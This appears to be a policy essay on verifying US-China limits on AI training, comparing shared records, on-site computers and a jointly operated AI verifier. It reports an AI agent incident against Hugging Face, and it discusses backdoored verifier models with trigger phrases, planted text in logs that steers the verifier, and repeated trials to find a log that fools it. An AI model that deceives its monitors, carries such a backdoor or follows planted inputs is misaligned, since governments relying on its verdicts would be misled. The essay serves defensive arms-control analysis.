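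The two accounts agree on the main cause. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names a highly capable internal research model as the primary cause, and the outside investigators attributed about 95 per cent of the agents to it. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears, because OpenAI supplied the records for both accounts and its own report drew partly on the outside investigation. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

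The accounts differ more in what they cover. OpenAI also described damage to its own research infrastructure, some of it after 13 July, but the outside investigators could not examine that. They also could not assess the company's safeguards, investigation or planned remedies. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had still not disclosed some matters. A reader commenting on the LessWrong forum's copy of the outside report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, called the terms of access "extremely restrictive" and wanted investigators to have powers like those of the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

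Even under the same terms, the investigators could have relied less on GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI had let them run an open-weight model on its premises. A weaker model would probably have missed more, but the passages where the two models' results differed would have helped the three investigators choose which transcripts to read themselves in their six days.

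## The alternative of one jointly operated AI verifier

The parties to an agreement could jointly operate one AI verifier and agree in advance to accept its verdict. Its main attraction is that it might get better evidence, because the monitored state could let a sealed machine analyze records that it would never send to ten governments. If those governments would otherwise each download the same model to analyze the same logs, they would lose little independence by running it once, together.

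President Trump raised a version of this idea at the United Nations in September 2025, when he promised to help enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The convention bans biological weapons, but its members have never agreed on a way to check compliance. The US government had released few details when *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*, an article in Georgetown Security Studies Review, examined the plan. The article recommends using AI to help human analysts and argues against letting AI decide who has broken the treaty.

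### What one verifier could do better

National centres that receive only power readings have to guess how efficiently the chips work. A joint verifier could read the training log, code, data and checkpoints, and repeat parts of the run. This access could matter more than the number of analysts. Suppose each of ten national centres, with only power readings, misses 60 per cent of violations. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, about 30 per cent of violations would escape all ten. A single verifier that had the full records and missed 20 per cent would catch more than the ten centres combined.

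A joint verifier would give small states the same service as large ones. Chile would receive the verdict at the same time as the United States, without hiring engineers or asking an ally what the records mean. The work would also cost less, because ten national centres that each rented 200 chips to repeat samples of training runs would together spend about $50 million a year, while one verifier could do the job for $5 million.

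The verifier would apply one standard to everyone. Governments would have to agree on assumptions such as the utilisation rate only once, preferably before anyone was under suspicion. The verifier could also read records as they arrived, faster than any team of human investigators.

An AI verifier can also erase the data it examines. Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification* that human inspectors remember what they see, whereas both governments can check that a program keeps and transmits only the agreed result.

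### A model as the go-between

In a classic puzzle, two millionaires want to find out who is richer without revealing how much money they have. They could each tell a trusted friend, or use a cryptographic protocol that makes the friend unnecessary. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing the friend with an AI model. The two sides agree on the model, the prompt, the inputs it may receive and the outputs it may give. Each then sends its secret to the sealed model, which returns only a permitted output.

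Cryptography is the better choice for the millionaires' problem, because comparing two numbers is easy. It works poorly on long, untidy records that need interpretation. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites a cryptographic system that takes about five minutes to produce one token from a model with 7 billion weights. At that rate, a 1,000-token answer would take about three and a half days.

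Shumailov and colleagues give an example close to arms control. A regulator wants to know whether a company stores customers' data insecurely, and the company wants to protect its business secrets. They agree on a model and a prompt. The model examines the company's code and database but cannot change them, and it can answer only yes or no. For a limit on AI training, the parties could prompt the model to check whether any run in the records exceeded 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> model operations, and permit only the answers "within the limit", "over it" and "unable to tell".

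Restricting the answers protects the monitored state even if the model is corrupt. A choice among three answers carries at most 1.6 bits of information (log<sub>2</sub> 3), so four reports a year would carry about six bits. A one-terabyte AI model contains 8 trillion bits. A rival that secretly controlled the verifier could therefore steal almost nothing through its answers, though it might still try to send information through their timing or the machine's power use.

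Verifying states have no such protection against a wrong answer. The monitored state can rely mostly on the sealed box, but the verifying states have to rely on the model inside it. Shumailov and colleagues accept that their guarantees are weaker than those of cryptography. If a question has no exact definition, such as whether a company stores data dangerously, nobody can prove mathematically that a model has answered it correctly.

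### The neutral data centre

The verifier would also need a building that both sides trusted. Harack and colleagues, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describe a "neutral mutually verified data center", which the states would build, maintain and guard together. It would work like this:

1. The monitored state runs its computations in its own data centre, where equipment that both sides have inspected produces hash commitments to the records.
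2. It later sends the records, in encrypted form, to the neutral centre, which checks them against the commitments.
3. The verifying state supplies its tests, also in encrypted form.
4. The neutral centre runs the tests on the records and gives both states the results.
5. It deletes the records.

The verifying state has good reasons to keep its tests secret. As Harack explains, a state that knew the tests could design its work to pass them while still doing what the agreement was meant to prevent. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon might also contain dangerous knowledge.

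Under this arrangement, each verifying state could bring its own tests and reach its own verdict, so no common judge would be needed. A joint AI verifier could use the same building but would replace the separate tests with one model. Governments could therefore start work on the building before agreeing on who would judge compliance, much as seismologists designed a data exchange before anyone had negotiated the test ban.

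Parts of the technology already work. Harack describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, in which organisations inspected each other's code and then ran it on data that each kept private. He thinks they could use the method at scale today for commercial AI. But the method relies on confidential computing, which he warns may not withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

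The neutral centre could enforce only rules that software can check using digital records. Harack and colleagues also think their design is not enough for models that use outside tools such as the internet, because these tools could carry data in or out. This is a serious limitation, since AI agents use such tools for much of their work.

### What each government has to believe

To accept the verdict, the parties must first believe that the hardware runs the agreed model. Duddu and He, who built the first working version of Shumailov's idea, had the machine calculate a hash of the model's weights and sign it with a key built into the hardware. The signature also covers a fresh random number from the checker, so nobody can reuse an old certificate. Hashing the model took about a minute, and the certificates added less than 0.2 per cent to the running time.

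The evidence is good but limited, because Duddu and He assume that everyone trusts the chip's manufacturer and don't deal with attacks that read secrets from a machine's power use or other physical traces. Beijing would have little reason to trust a certificate that depends on keys from Intel and Nvidia. It also couldn't inspect the chips thoroughly, because examining the entire structure of an advanced chip destroys it, according to Harack and colleagues. A better check would be to run the same model on American and Chinese chips and compare the answers. Cankaya's work on reproducing rounding errors could make such comparisons exact, although he has tested it only against Nvidia hardware.

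A certificate shows which model ran, but not how the model will behave. Its developer could have trained it with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour such as answering "within the limit" whenever a log contains a certain phrase. If the phrase is four words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> possibilities, and testing them all at a million per second would take about 200,000 years.

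Auditors therefore need to look for traces in the model's weights or training data. In a 2025 exercise, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could send the model questions but had no access to its weights or training data, failed. Audits can work when auditors have such access, but an intelligence service would try much harder to hide its traces. Shumailov and colleagues assume that someone has already checked the model for known backdoors.

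The monitored state could also steer the model through its inputs, because it writes much of what the verifier reads. For example, it could claim in a comment in its training code that inspectors had already approved the run. Duddu and He tested a related attack, using hostile questions to try to make three small open-weight models reveal secrets. Without defences, two of the models did so in nearly every trial. After extra training, and with a second model checking and rewriting their answers, leakage fell to an average of 5 per cent or less.

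Their experiment measured leaked secrets, not altered verdicts, so the 5 per cent may not apply to a treaty verifier. If it did, that rate would be far too high. Both governments would need copies of the model to inspect it, so a government that wanted to cheat could try altered logs on its own copy. If one altered log in 20 fooled the model, 60 attempts would give the government a 95 per cent chance of finding one that worked, and it would submit only that log. Shumailov and colleagues recognise this danger with open models. Keeping some of the verifier's tests secret, as in the Oxford design, would make these trials less useful.

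Even an honest, untampered model might not recognise a violation. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to check colourings of 1,000 random networks, where a colouring was valid if no two connected points had the same colour. Of the colourings the model approved, 83 per cent were valid, but it approved only 14 per cent of the valid ones. Google has long since replaced the model, so these scores are mainly of historical interest. A more lasting finding is that the model wrote correct code for the check more often than it did the check correctly itself. A joint verifier should therefore use ordinary programs for jobs like adding up operations, and AI where the records need interpretation.

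The Hugging Face investigation and the experiment by Miao and colleagues showed that newer models still make mistakes when they interpret records. Neither measured how often a model would miss a treaty violation, but both are reasons not to assume that a capable model is a reliable monitor.

Protecting secrets can also make a model less accurate. In one of Duddu and He's tests, models had to identify what several private lists had in common. With the defences on, Google's Gemma model scored 0.64 out of 1, down from 0.78, though the other two models' scores barely changed.

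### When every government gets the same wrong answer

If two national centres each miss 20 per cent of violations, and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss the same 12 per cent. A joint verifier with the same skill misses 20 per cent, and so does every government that relies on it. National centres may also disagree, which gives someone a reason to re-examine the data. A joint verifier issues the same clean report whether it overlooked a violation or there was none to find.

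More clean reports don't solve this. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival is cheating, and a one in five chance that a cheat has found a blind spot in the verifier. Suppose also that the verifier catches all other cheating and never raises a false alarm. After one clean report, the chance that the rival is cheating is:

(0.2 × 0.2) ÷ (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) = 0.048, or about 5 per cent

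If each report had an independent one in five chance of missing the violation, a second clean report would reduce the probability of a violation from 5 per cent to about 1 per cent. But a cheat that has found a blind spot can keep using it, so the probability stays at 5 per cent however many clean reports follow.

Duddu and He's experiment contains a small example of how a shared error can escape notice. They used the model Qwen3-8B to catch answers that paraphrased a secret, and a separate copy of Qwen3-8B to count the leaks that remained. The second copy could easily miss a paraphrase that the first had missed. Their count of secrets that the models repeated word for word doesn't have this problem, because it came from a simple text search.

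The test ban also has shared software, NET-VISA, that analyses recordings automatically, but states can get those recordings and look for events it missed. A joint AI verifier that deleted its inputs would be more like an information barrier, but its task would be much harder.

A single standard might not treat states equally either. According to Georgetown Security Studies Review, 113 members of the Biological Weapons Convention submitted voluntary reports on their activities, but 74 restricted access to theirs. An AI system that used only public data would mostly scrutinise the states that were open. A verifier for AI training could have a similar bias if its developers tested it mainly on logs from American chips and software.

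### How much independence the safeguards restore

States could test the verifier by planting violations. The United States, for example, could prepare false logs from its own data centres and submit them alongside real ones. If the verifier caught all 300 planted violations, the 3/n rule would put its miss rate for similar ones below 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. These tests restore some independent judgement, because each government decides what a violation might look like. They can't measure how the verifier handles tricks that nobody has thought of, and a verifier with a backdoor would pass unless a test happened to contain the trigger.

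Running several models would help more with ordinary mistakes, although leading models from different companies share many of their errors. The states could require a closer look whenever any model raised an alarm. But all the models would read records from the same monitored state, so all of them could miss a convincing false log. Harack and colleagues also suggest using several neutral data centres in different jurisdictions. This would protect against one centre being compromised, but not against a flaw in the model if every centre ran the same one.

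Human reviewers could bring a different kind of judgement. Harack and colleagues leave open whether people should take part routinely or only when the software gives an ambiguous result. Reviewers who saw only ambiguous or suspicious cases would never see a violation that the verifier had confidently cleared. To catch such violations, they would also need to check a random sample of cleared records, which would show people secrets that the sealed machine was supposed to protect.

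The verifier could also record its reasoning, which would help reviewers find a mistaken step. The parties could keep the record sealed until a dispute arose. But because the verifier itself produces the record, it does not give anyone an independent view of the evidence.

### Checking the outputs or checking the inputs

Suppose a verifier reads 10 million customer requests for signs of fraud, flags 40, and gives a reason for each. Other states can study the 40 explanations and may find that some of the alarms are false. But any fraud the verifier missed is among the 9,999,960 requests it didn't flag, and the states have no explanations to study for those.

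Publishing an explanation for every request would hardly help. If a fraudster disguised a request as one for help with a letter to a landlord and the verifier believed it, the verifier would repeat that false description in its explanation. Any number of governments could read the explanation without finding anything wrong, because the clue was in the original request.

| What other states can examine | Can they expose a false accusation? | Can they find a missed violation? |
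|---|---|---|
| The verdict | Only with evidence from elsewhere | Only with evidence from elsewhere |
| The verdict and the reasoning | Sometimes, if the reasoning contains a visible mistake | Rarely, unless the reasoning contradicts itself or other evidence |
| The sealed records, using their own software | Yes, if the software is good enough | Yes, if the software recognises the violation |
| Their own copy of the records | Yes, if their analysts are good enough | Yes, and they can keep looking for years |

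*If you can't trust then verify* describes a design in which an auditing computer releases only a signed message confirming that an exchange with a model complied with the treaty and that repeating the calculation gave the recorded result. Other states can use the signature to confirm that the message came from that computer, but they can't tell whether the computer missed something in the exchange.

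The third row of the table describes a compromise. The neutral centre could keep the records in encrypted form instead of deleting them, and states could later run new software on them there without taking a copy home. Harack and colleagues describe encryption that needs keys from both states, and a version in which neutral parties hold keys too. If only the two states held keys, a state that had cheated could block a later analysis by withholding its key. The agreement would therefore have to let the neutral parties and the verifying state decrypt the records together, inside the centre. The monitored state would have to accept that its secrets were stored permanently in a building it didn't fully control.

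### Whether rivals would accept the verdict

Rivals in two-party agreements have usually preferred to inspect each other. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* counts 99 ways of checking compliance across 31 agreements. The parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 cases in two-party agreements, and in 53 per cent of cases in agreements with more members. This is a discouraging precedent for a joint verifier between the United States and China, but not a decisive one, because those negotiators had no machine that could examine secret information and then erase it.

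An ambiguous result would be the hardest to accept. Daley imagines a secretariat, governed jointly by the parties, that would compare reports of chip use with other evidence and ask for more access when something looked wrong. But he points out that no cryptographic protocol can determine whom the parties should trust to judge unclear evidence. If a joint verifier returned "unable to tell", the parties would still have to settle whom to trust.

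Georgetown Security Studies Review expects states to reject "black box" judgements of their compliance. It proposes treating an AI system's findings as concerns to investigate. Each finding would come with an explanation, and the accused state would have time to reply in writing before governments consult each other. This procedure is fairer than an automatic verdict, but it loses much of the speed and finality that made a joint verifier attractive. The accused state would also need to show the others enough of its records to support its reply.

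## One suspected training run under three arrangements

To test ideas about verification, Daley sketches a treaty between the United States and China. Each country would have to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computing, and let the other monitor it. An undeclared run above that amount would break the treaty. Both countries could still train large models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is much stricter, since it would restrict the scale of training itself.

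Daley assumes that both countries want to avoid surprises enough to accept some monitoring. A country that expected a lead in AI to last might not, because it would gain from surprise.

He does not specify the amount, so this example sets the limit at 10<sup>25</sup> operations and places the facility with 10,000 chips in China. At 40 per cent utilisation, the facility performs about 3.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations a day, so a continuous run would pass the limit on its 29th day.

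China has declared that the site only answers customers' questions, so its chips should be busy by day and quieter at night. From 1 March the power meters and chip counters show them busy around the clock. By 10 March the pattern has lasted too long to be explained by an unusual week. Either China is training an undeclared model, which will pass the limit on 29 March, or a customer is paying the operator to translate an enormous archive at night.

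### Records sent to both capitals

China sends the power and chip records to Washington every day and receives the same records from American sites. American analysts can compare the Chinese records with satellite images, chip purchases and whatever their spies report. They can also check whether other Chinese sites changed at the same time. This check matters because three such sites sharing one run would pass the limit on 10 March, just as the pattern became clear.

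But the analysts can't tell whether the computers are training a model or doing translation. Readings taken every second might show regular dips between training steps, though an operator hiding a training run would smooth them out. As with the Makanchi signal, both governments would accept the recording but argue about its cause. China could clear itself only by opening the site or the customer's files. In Daley's treaty, a technical secretariat governed jointly by the two countries would then request "managed access", a visit with limits on what the visitors see.

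If China is innocent and refuses, the false alarm could last for months. If it is guilty and slowed its training to imitate normal use, the analysts would have noticed nothing in March, but they would still have the readings and could find the run later. Keeping the readings also lets Washington learn about much more than this one site including, according to Daley, how quickly a state can mobilise its computing, where the bottlenecks are and how often its chips break down.

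The American government could show Congress a graph that any engineer can check, although it proves only that the chips were busy. The graph might persuade undecided legislators, and third states such as Chile if the two governments let them see it. Better monitoring data can't answer some opponents, who object to AI arms control itself. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) takes that position, and an analysis from the National Institute for Public Policy, which published the article, calls it a category error to treat AI as a weapon that inspectors can count and cap.

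### Each side's computer at the site

Under in-facility analysis, the site has been sending hashes of its traffic out of the building all along. On 11 March, Washington challenges a random selection from the previous ten days, and both governments' computers analyze the original records in the audit room.

They need to find out whether the customers' traffic explains how busy the chips were. If the whole site did nothing but answer requests, it would produce about 15 million tokens a second, based on scaling up Cankaya's estimate for 256 chips. If the records contain roughly that many tokens, and re-execution gives the recorded answers, the translation job is real. If they contain only 3 million a second, four-fifths of the chips' capacity is unexplained. China could blame inefficient software, but the computers can time the repeated work to check this.

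*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a related test that limits how much hidden information could have left the site. The better a permitted computation predicts each token that leaves, the less room there is to smuggle out the results of an undeclared one. China could still train a secret model but would struggle to get it out of the building. This is a useful second safeguard, but the treaty requires proof that a forbidden run took place, which the test would not provide.

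If the equipment is already in place, both capitals might have an answer by 15 March, two weeks before the limit. Little information beyond that answer would leak. But the audit room is cut off from the outside world, so a run split among three sites would be hard to detect unless China brought the records from all three to one room.

A mismatch could also be innocent. Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* gives the example of a cosmic ray that flips one digit in a computer's memory. It cites the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons as a warning against escalating over ambiguous technical evidence. The draft leaves the investigation procedure open, but Cankaya wants it to require increasingly detailed disclosures until the two sides can attribute the mismatch to error or malice. If both computers instead accept a forged customer log, Washington can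 challenge it again for as long as China keeps the original.

The American government could say at home that its own computer had checked the records, but Chile had no computer in the room. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes that when several providers repeat a computation and a referee settles their disputes, only one provider has to be honest, but a single outsider can't verify the result alone. A cryptographic proof would let Chile verify the result alone, but it would take much more computing.

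### One verdict from a joint AI verifier

Here the workload records from every Chinese site go to the neutral data centre, along with the power readings. The suspected site's 325 terabytes a day would use less than a third of the capacity of one fast cable. The verifier does the same accounting as the two computers in the audit room, and on 11 March it could report "as declared", "not as declared" or "unable to tell" for the site's work. It could also add up the work of a run divided among several sites. Only the answer would leave the sealed machine.

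A wrong answer would be hard to correct. If the verifier misclassified the translation job as training, China would be wrongly accused after promising to accept the verifier's finding, and it could not use the records to appeal if the verifier had already deleted them. If the verifier missed a real training run, both governments would receive the same reassuring report and have nothing to re-examine. If it returned "unable to tell", they would know no more than they did before the check.

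Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* criticises *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for a US-Chinese slowdown. It objects to the idea that verification can work without trust, because the parties would still have to trust the declarations, the hardware, the inspectors, the rules of evidence and whoever settles disputes. This objection applies to all three arrangements, but it is most damaging to a joint verifier, because a senator who doubts the verifier has only its verdict to go on. If the senator doubted the American computer in the audit room instead, American engineers could answer questions about it.

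| | Records sent to both capitals | Each side's computer at the site | Joint AI verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees what | Analysts in both capitals see power and chip records | Both computers see workload records; people see a short result | One sealed system sees all records; people see the verdict |
| How soon | Suspicion by 10 March, perhaps never an answer | About 15 March | About 11 March |
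| What leaks | Timing, scale and reliability of China's computing | The agreed result, plus one bit for each deliberate fault | The verdict, unless the machine is compromised |
| Missed violation | Power use looks normal; analysts can look again later | Both computers accept a false log; they can recheck it while China keeps it | Everyone gets the same clean report, with no records to recheck |
| False alarm | Translation looks like training, and suspicion lingers | A fault looks like cheating until the two sides trace it | China can't use deleted records to clear itself |
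| Evidence for sceptics at home | A graph anyone can check, but an ambiguous one | A result from the government's own computer | The word of a shared machine |
| Evidence for third states | The same graph, if they receive it | A signed result they can't check alone | A verdict they can't check |

If the equipment worked as planned, the computers at the site would handle this case best. They would produce a result before the limit, and neither government would have to rely on the other's machine. But other states would find it hard to judge the result without the power records.

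### Sorting the records by sensitivity

A mixed design could treat each kind of record according to how much it reveals.

Every party would receive chip inventories, satellite images and each site's average power use for every hour. Chile could check the power data on a laptop, since each site would produce only 24 numbers a day. Hourly averages would show when large projects start and stop, and that power use no longer fell at night, but they would not show the 11-second training steps.

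The more revealing records would stay in China, including second-by-second power readings, customers' requests, training logs and checkpoints. Only hash commitments to them would leave the country, and both governments' computers would examine samples on site. Cankaya and colleagues describe their hashing method as a source of raw evidence for later checks, so it would not itself show whether anyone had complied. The idea also has support in China, where *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, by Dong and published by Tsinghua University, recommends tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did. It adds that cryptography can prove such facts to outsiders without revealing a model's weights or data.

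A common analysis service would process the shared data for everyone and run a third computer in the audit room. Like the test ban's IDC, it would publish its methods and findings but leave the verdict to governments.

The case might then go like this:

1. On 10 March the common service reports that the site's power use doesn't match its declaration. Every party can check the figures.
2. On 11 March the United States requests an examination. China can still declare a training run at this point and accept monitoring.
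3. By 13 March China has to supply the challenged records in the audit room.
4. On 15 March the three computers report what share of the chips' work the records explain.
5. Either government can challenge the result, and each reaches its own verdict.

A late declaration would let China correct an honest mistake. It should still carry a penalty, such as extra inspections for a year, or states would hide every run until someone noticed. Daley proposes a rapid challenge process with consequences that increase gradually, from closer inspection to suspending access to each other's markets. Even if China refused to supply the records, Chile would have the power graph and would know that China had missed the deadline. This wouldn't prove a violation, but Chile would be much better off than if it had to choose between two governments' statements.

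States could settle some disputes about the analysis with a method from *Verde* (2025). Suppose China has declared a run, and China and the common service each repeat the same 1,000 training steps on their own computers but get different final weights. The two sides compare hashes of their results after step 500. If the hashes match, the disagreement arose later, and if they don't, it arose earlier. Halving the range ten times identifies a single step. The two sides then find the first operation within that step on which they differ, and a referee repeats only that operation. Repeating it takes about a hundredth of the computing needed to run the model, so a referee with a modest computer could resolve the dispute, provided that honest machines always produce identical results.

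This method can only check calculations. It can't determine whether an archive was really for a customer, and there would be no data to reanalyse if China never recorded the secret run. The parties would need people to investigate such questions. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors work alongside laboratory and data-centre employees and question them, as inspectors do at nuclear plants and banks. An engineer who knew about a secret run could also tell Washington which hours to challenge.

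### What exists today

The records that all parties would share are the closest to ready, since power meters and commercial satellites already exist. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe methods that governments or auditors could introduce in about a year to check where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. They designed the methods for American export controls, but think the same methods could also help monitor future AI agreements.

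Finding an undeclared site is less certain. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) finds that detection is feasible for facilities with computing power equal to 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, roughly the size of the site in this example. That figure rests on a single analysis. The paper leaves active concealment largely unexplored and doesn't cover how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

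The common service could already use confidential computing for less sensitive records, but extremely sensitive computations would need serious investment in data-centre security, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The service could therefore start with power readings and inventories while engineers worked on the audit room.

The audit room and its network taps are much further from ready. Of the 17 engineering tasks that taps and re-execution require, the hardware firm Amodo rated 4 as active, 6 as not started and 7 as not on track. These ratings come from a summary of Amodo's progress report by *Fides*, an open-source project that simulates such taps in software. Cankaya also leaves two basic questions open, namely where the verifying state's end of the system should be and how its equipment could raise an alarm that the monitored state couldn't block.

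Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent ways to verify an agreement, three of which depend on people, such as whistleblowers. Having independent methods would help if one failed, but many of the technologies involved do not exist yet or have not faced a serious attack.

The domestic institutions are missing too. Daley's treaty relies on national laws that would require laboratories and cloud companies to keep tamper-evident records. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The main federal testing agency has a budget of $15 million a year, while Britain's has almost $90 million. China has more regulation but divides oversight among several bodies. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues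 want the United States to speed up work on verification so that it has the option of an agreement later.

### A proposal from both countries' researchers

On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, by twelve researchers from the United States, China and elsewhere (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first draw on past cooperation to explore what verification between the two countries could and could not achieve. They then examine how to turn broad goals into specific, checkable claims, for example that a site trained no model above the limit. They discuss three approaches to checking such claims, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification.

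The mixed design divides records by sensitivity, so it could use oversight, proofs and infrastructure on the same site. The names suggest that oversight covers inspectors and interviews, proofs cover cryptography, and infrastructure covers chips, meters and taps. Shih and colleagues also regard the three approaches as complementary, and they stress that the mechanisms differ in maturity and need more testing.

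The paper is less specific about who would reach the verdict. Its abstract presents verification as a way to give countries "greater confidence that others are upholding" shared commitments, which implies that each country judges for itself. It names no body to settle disputes, and it leaves the choice of mutually acceptable arrangements to further research and talks with governments and industry. That is compatible with the mixed design, and also with a joint AI verifier, as long as governments remained free to reject its answer.
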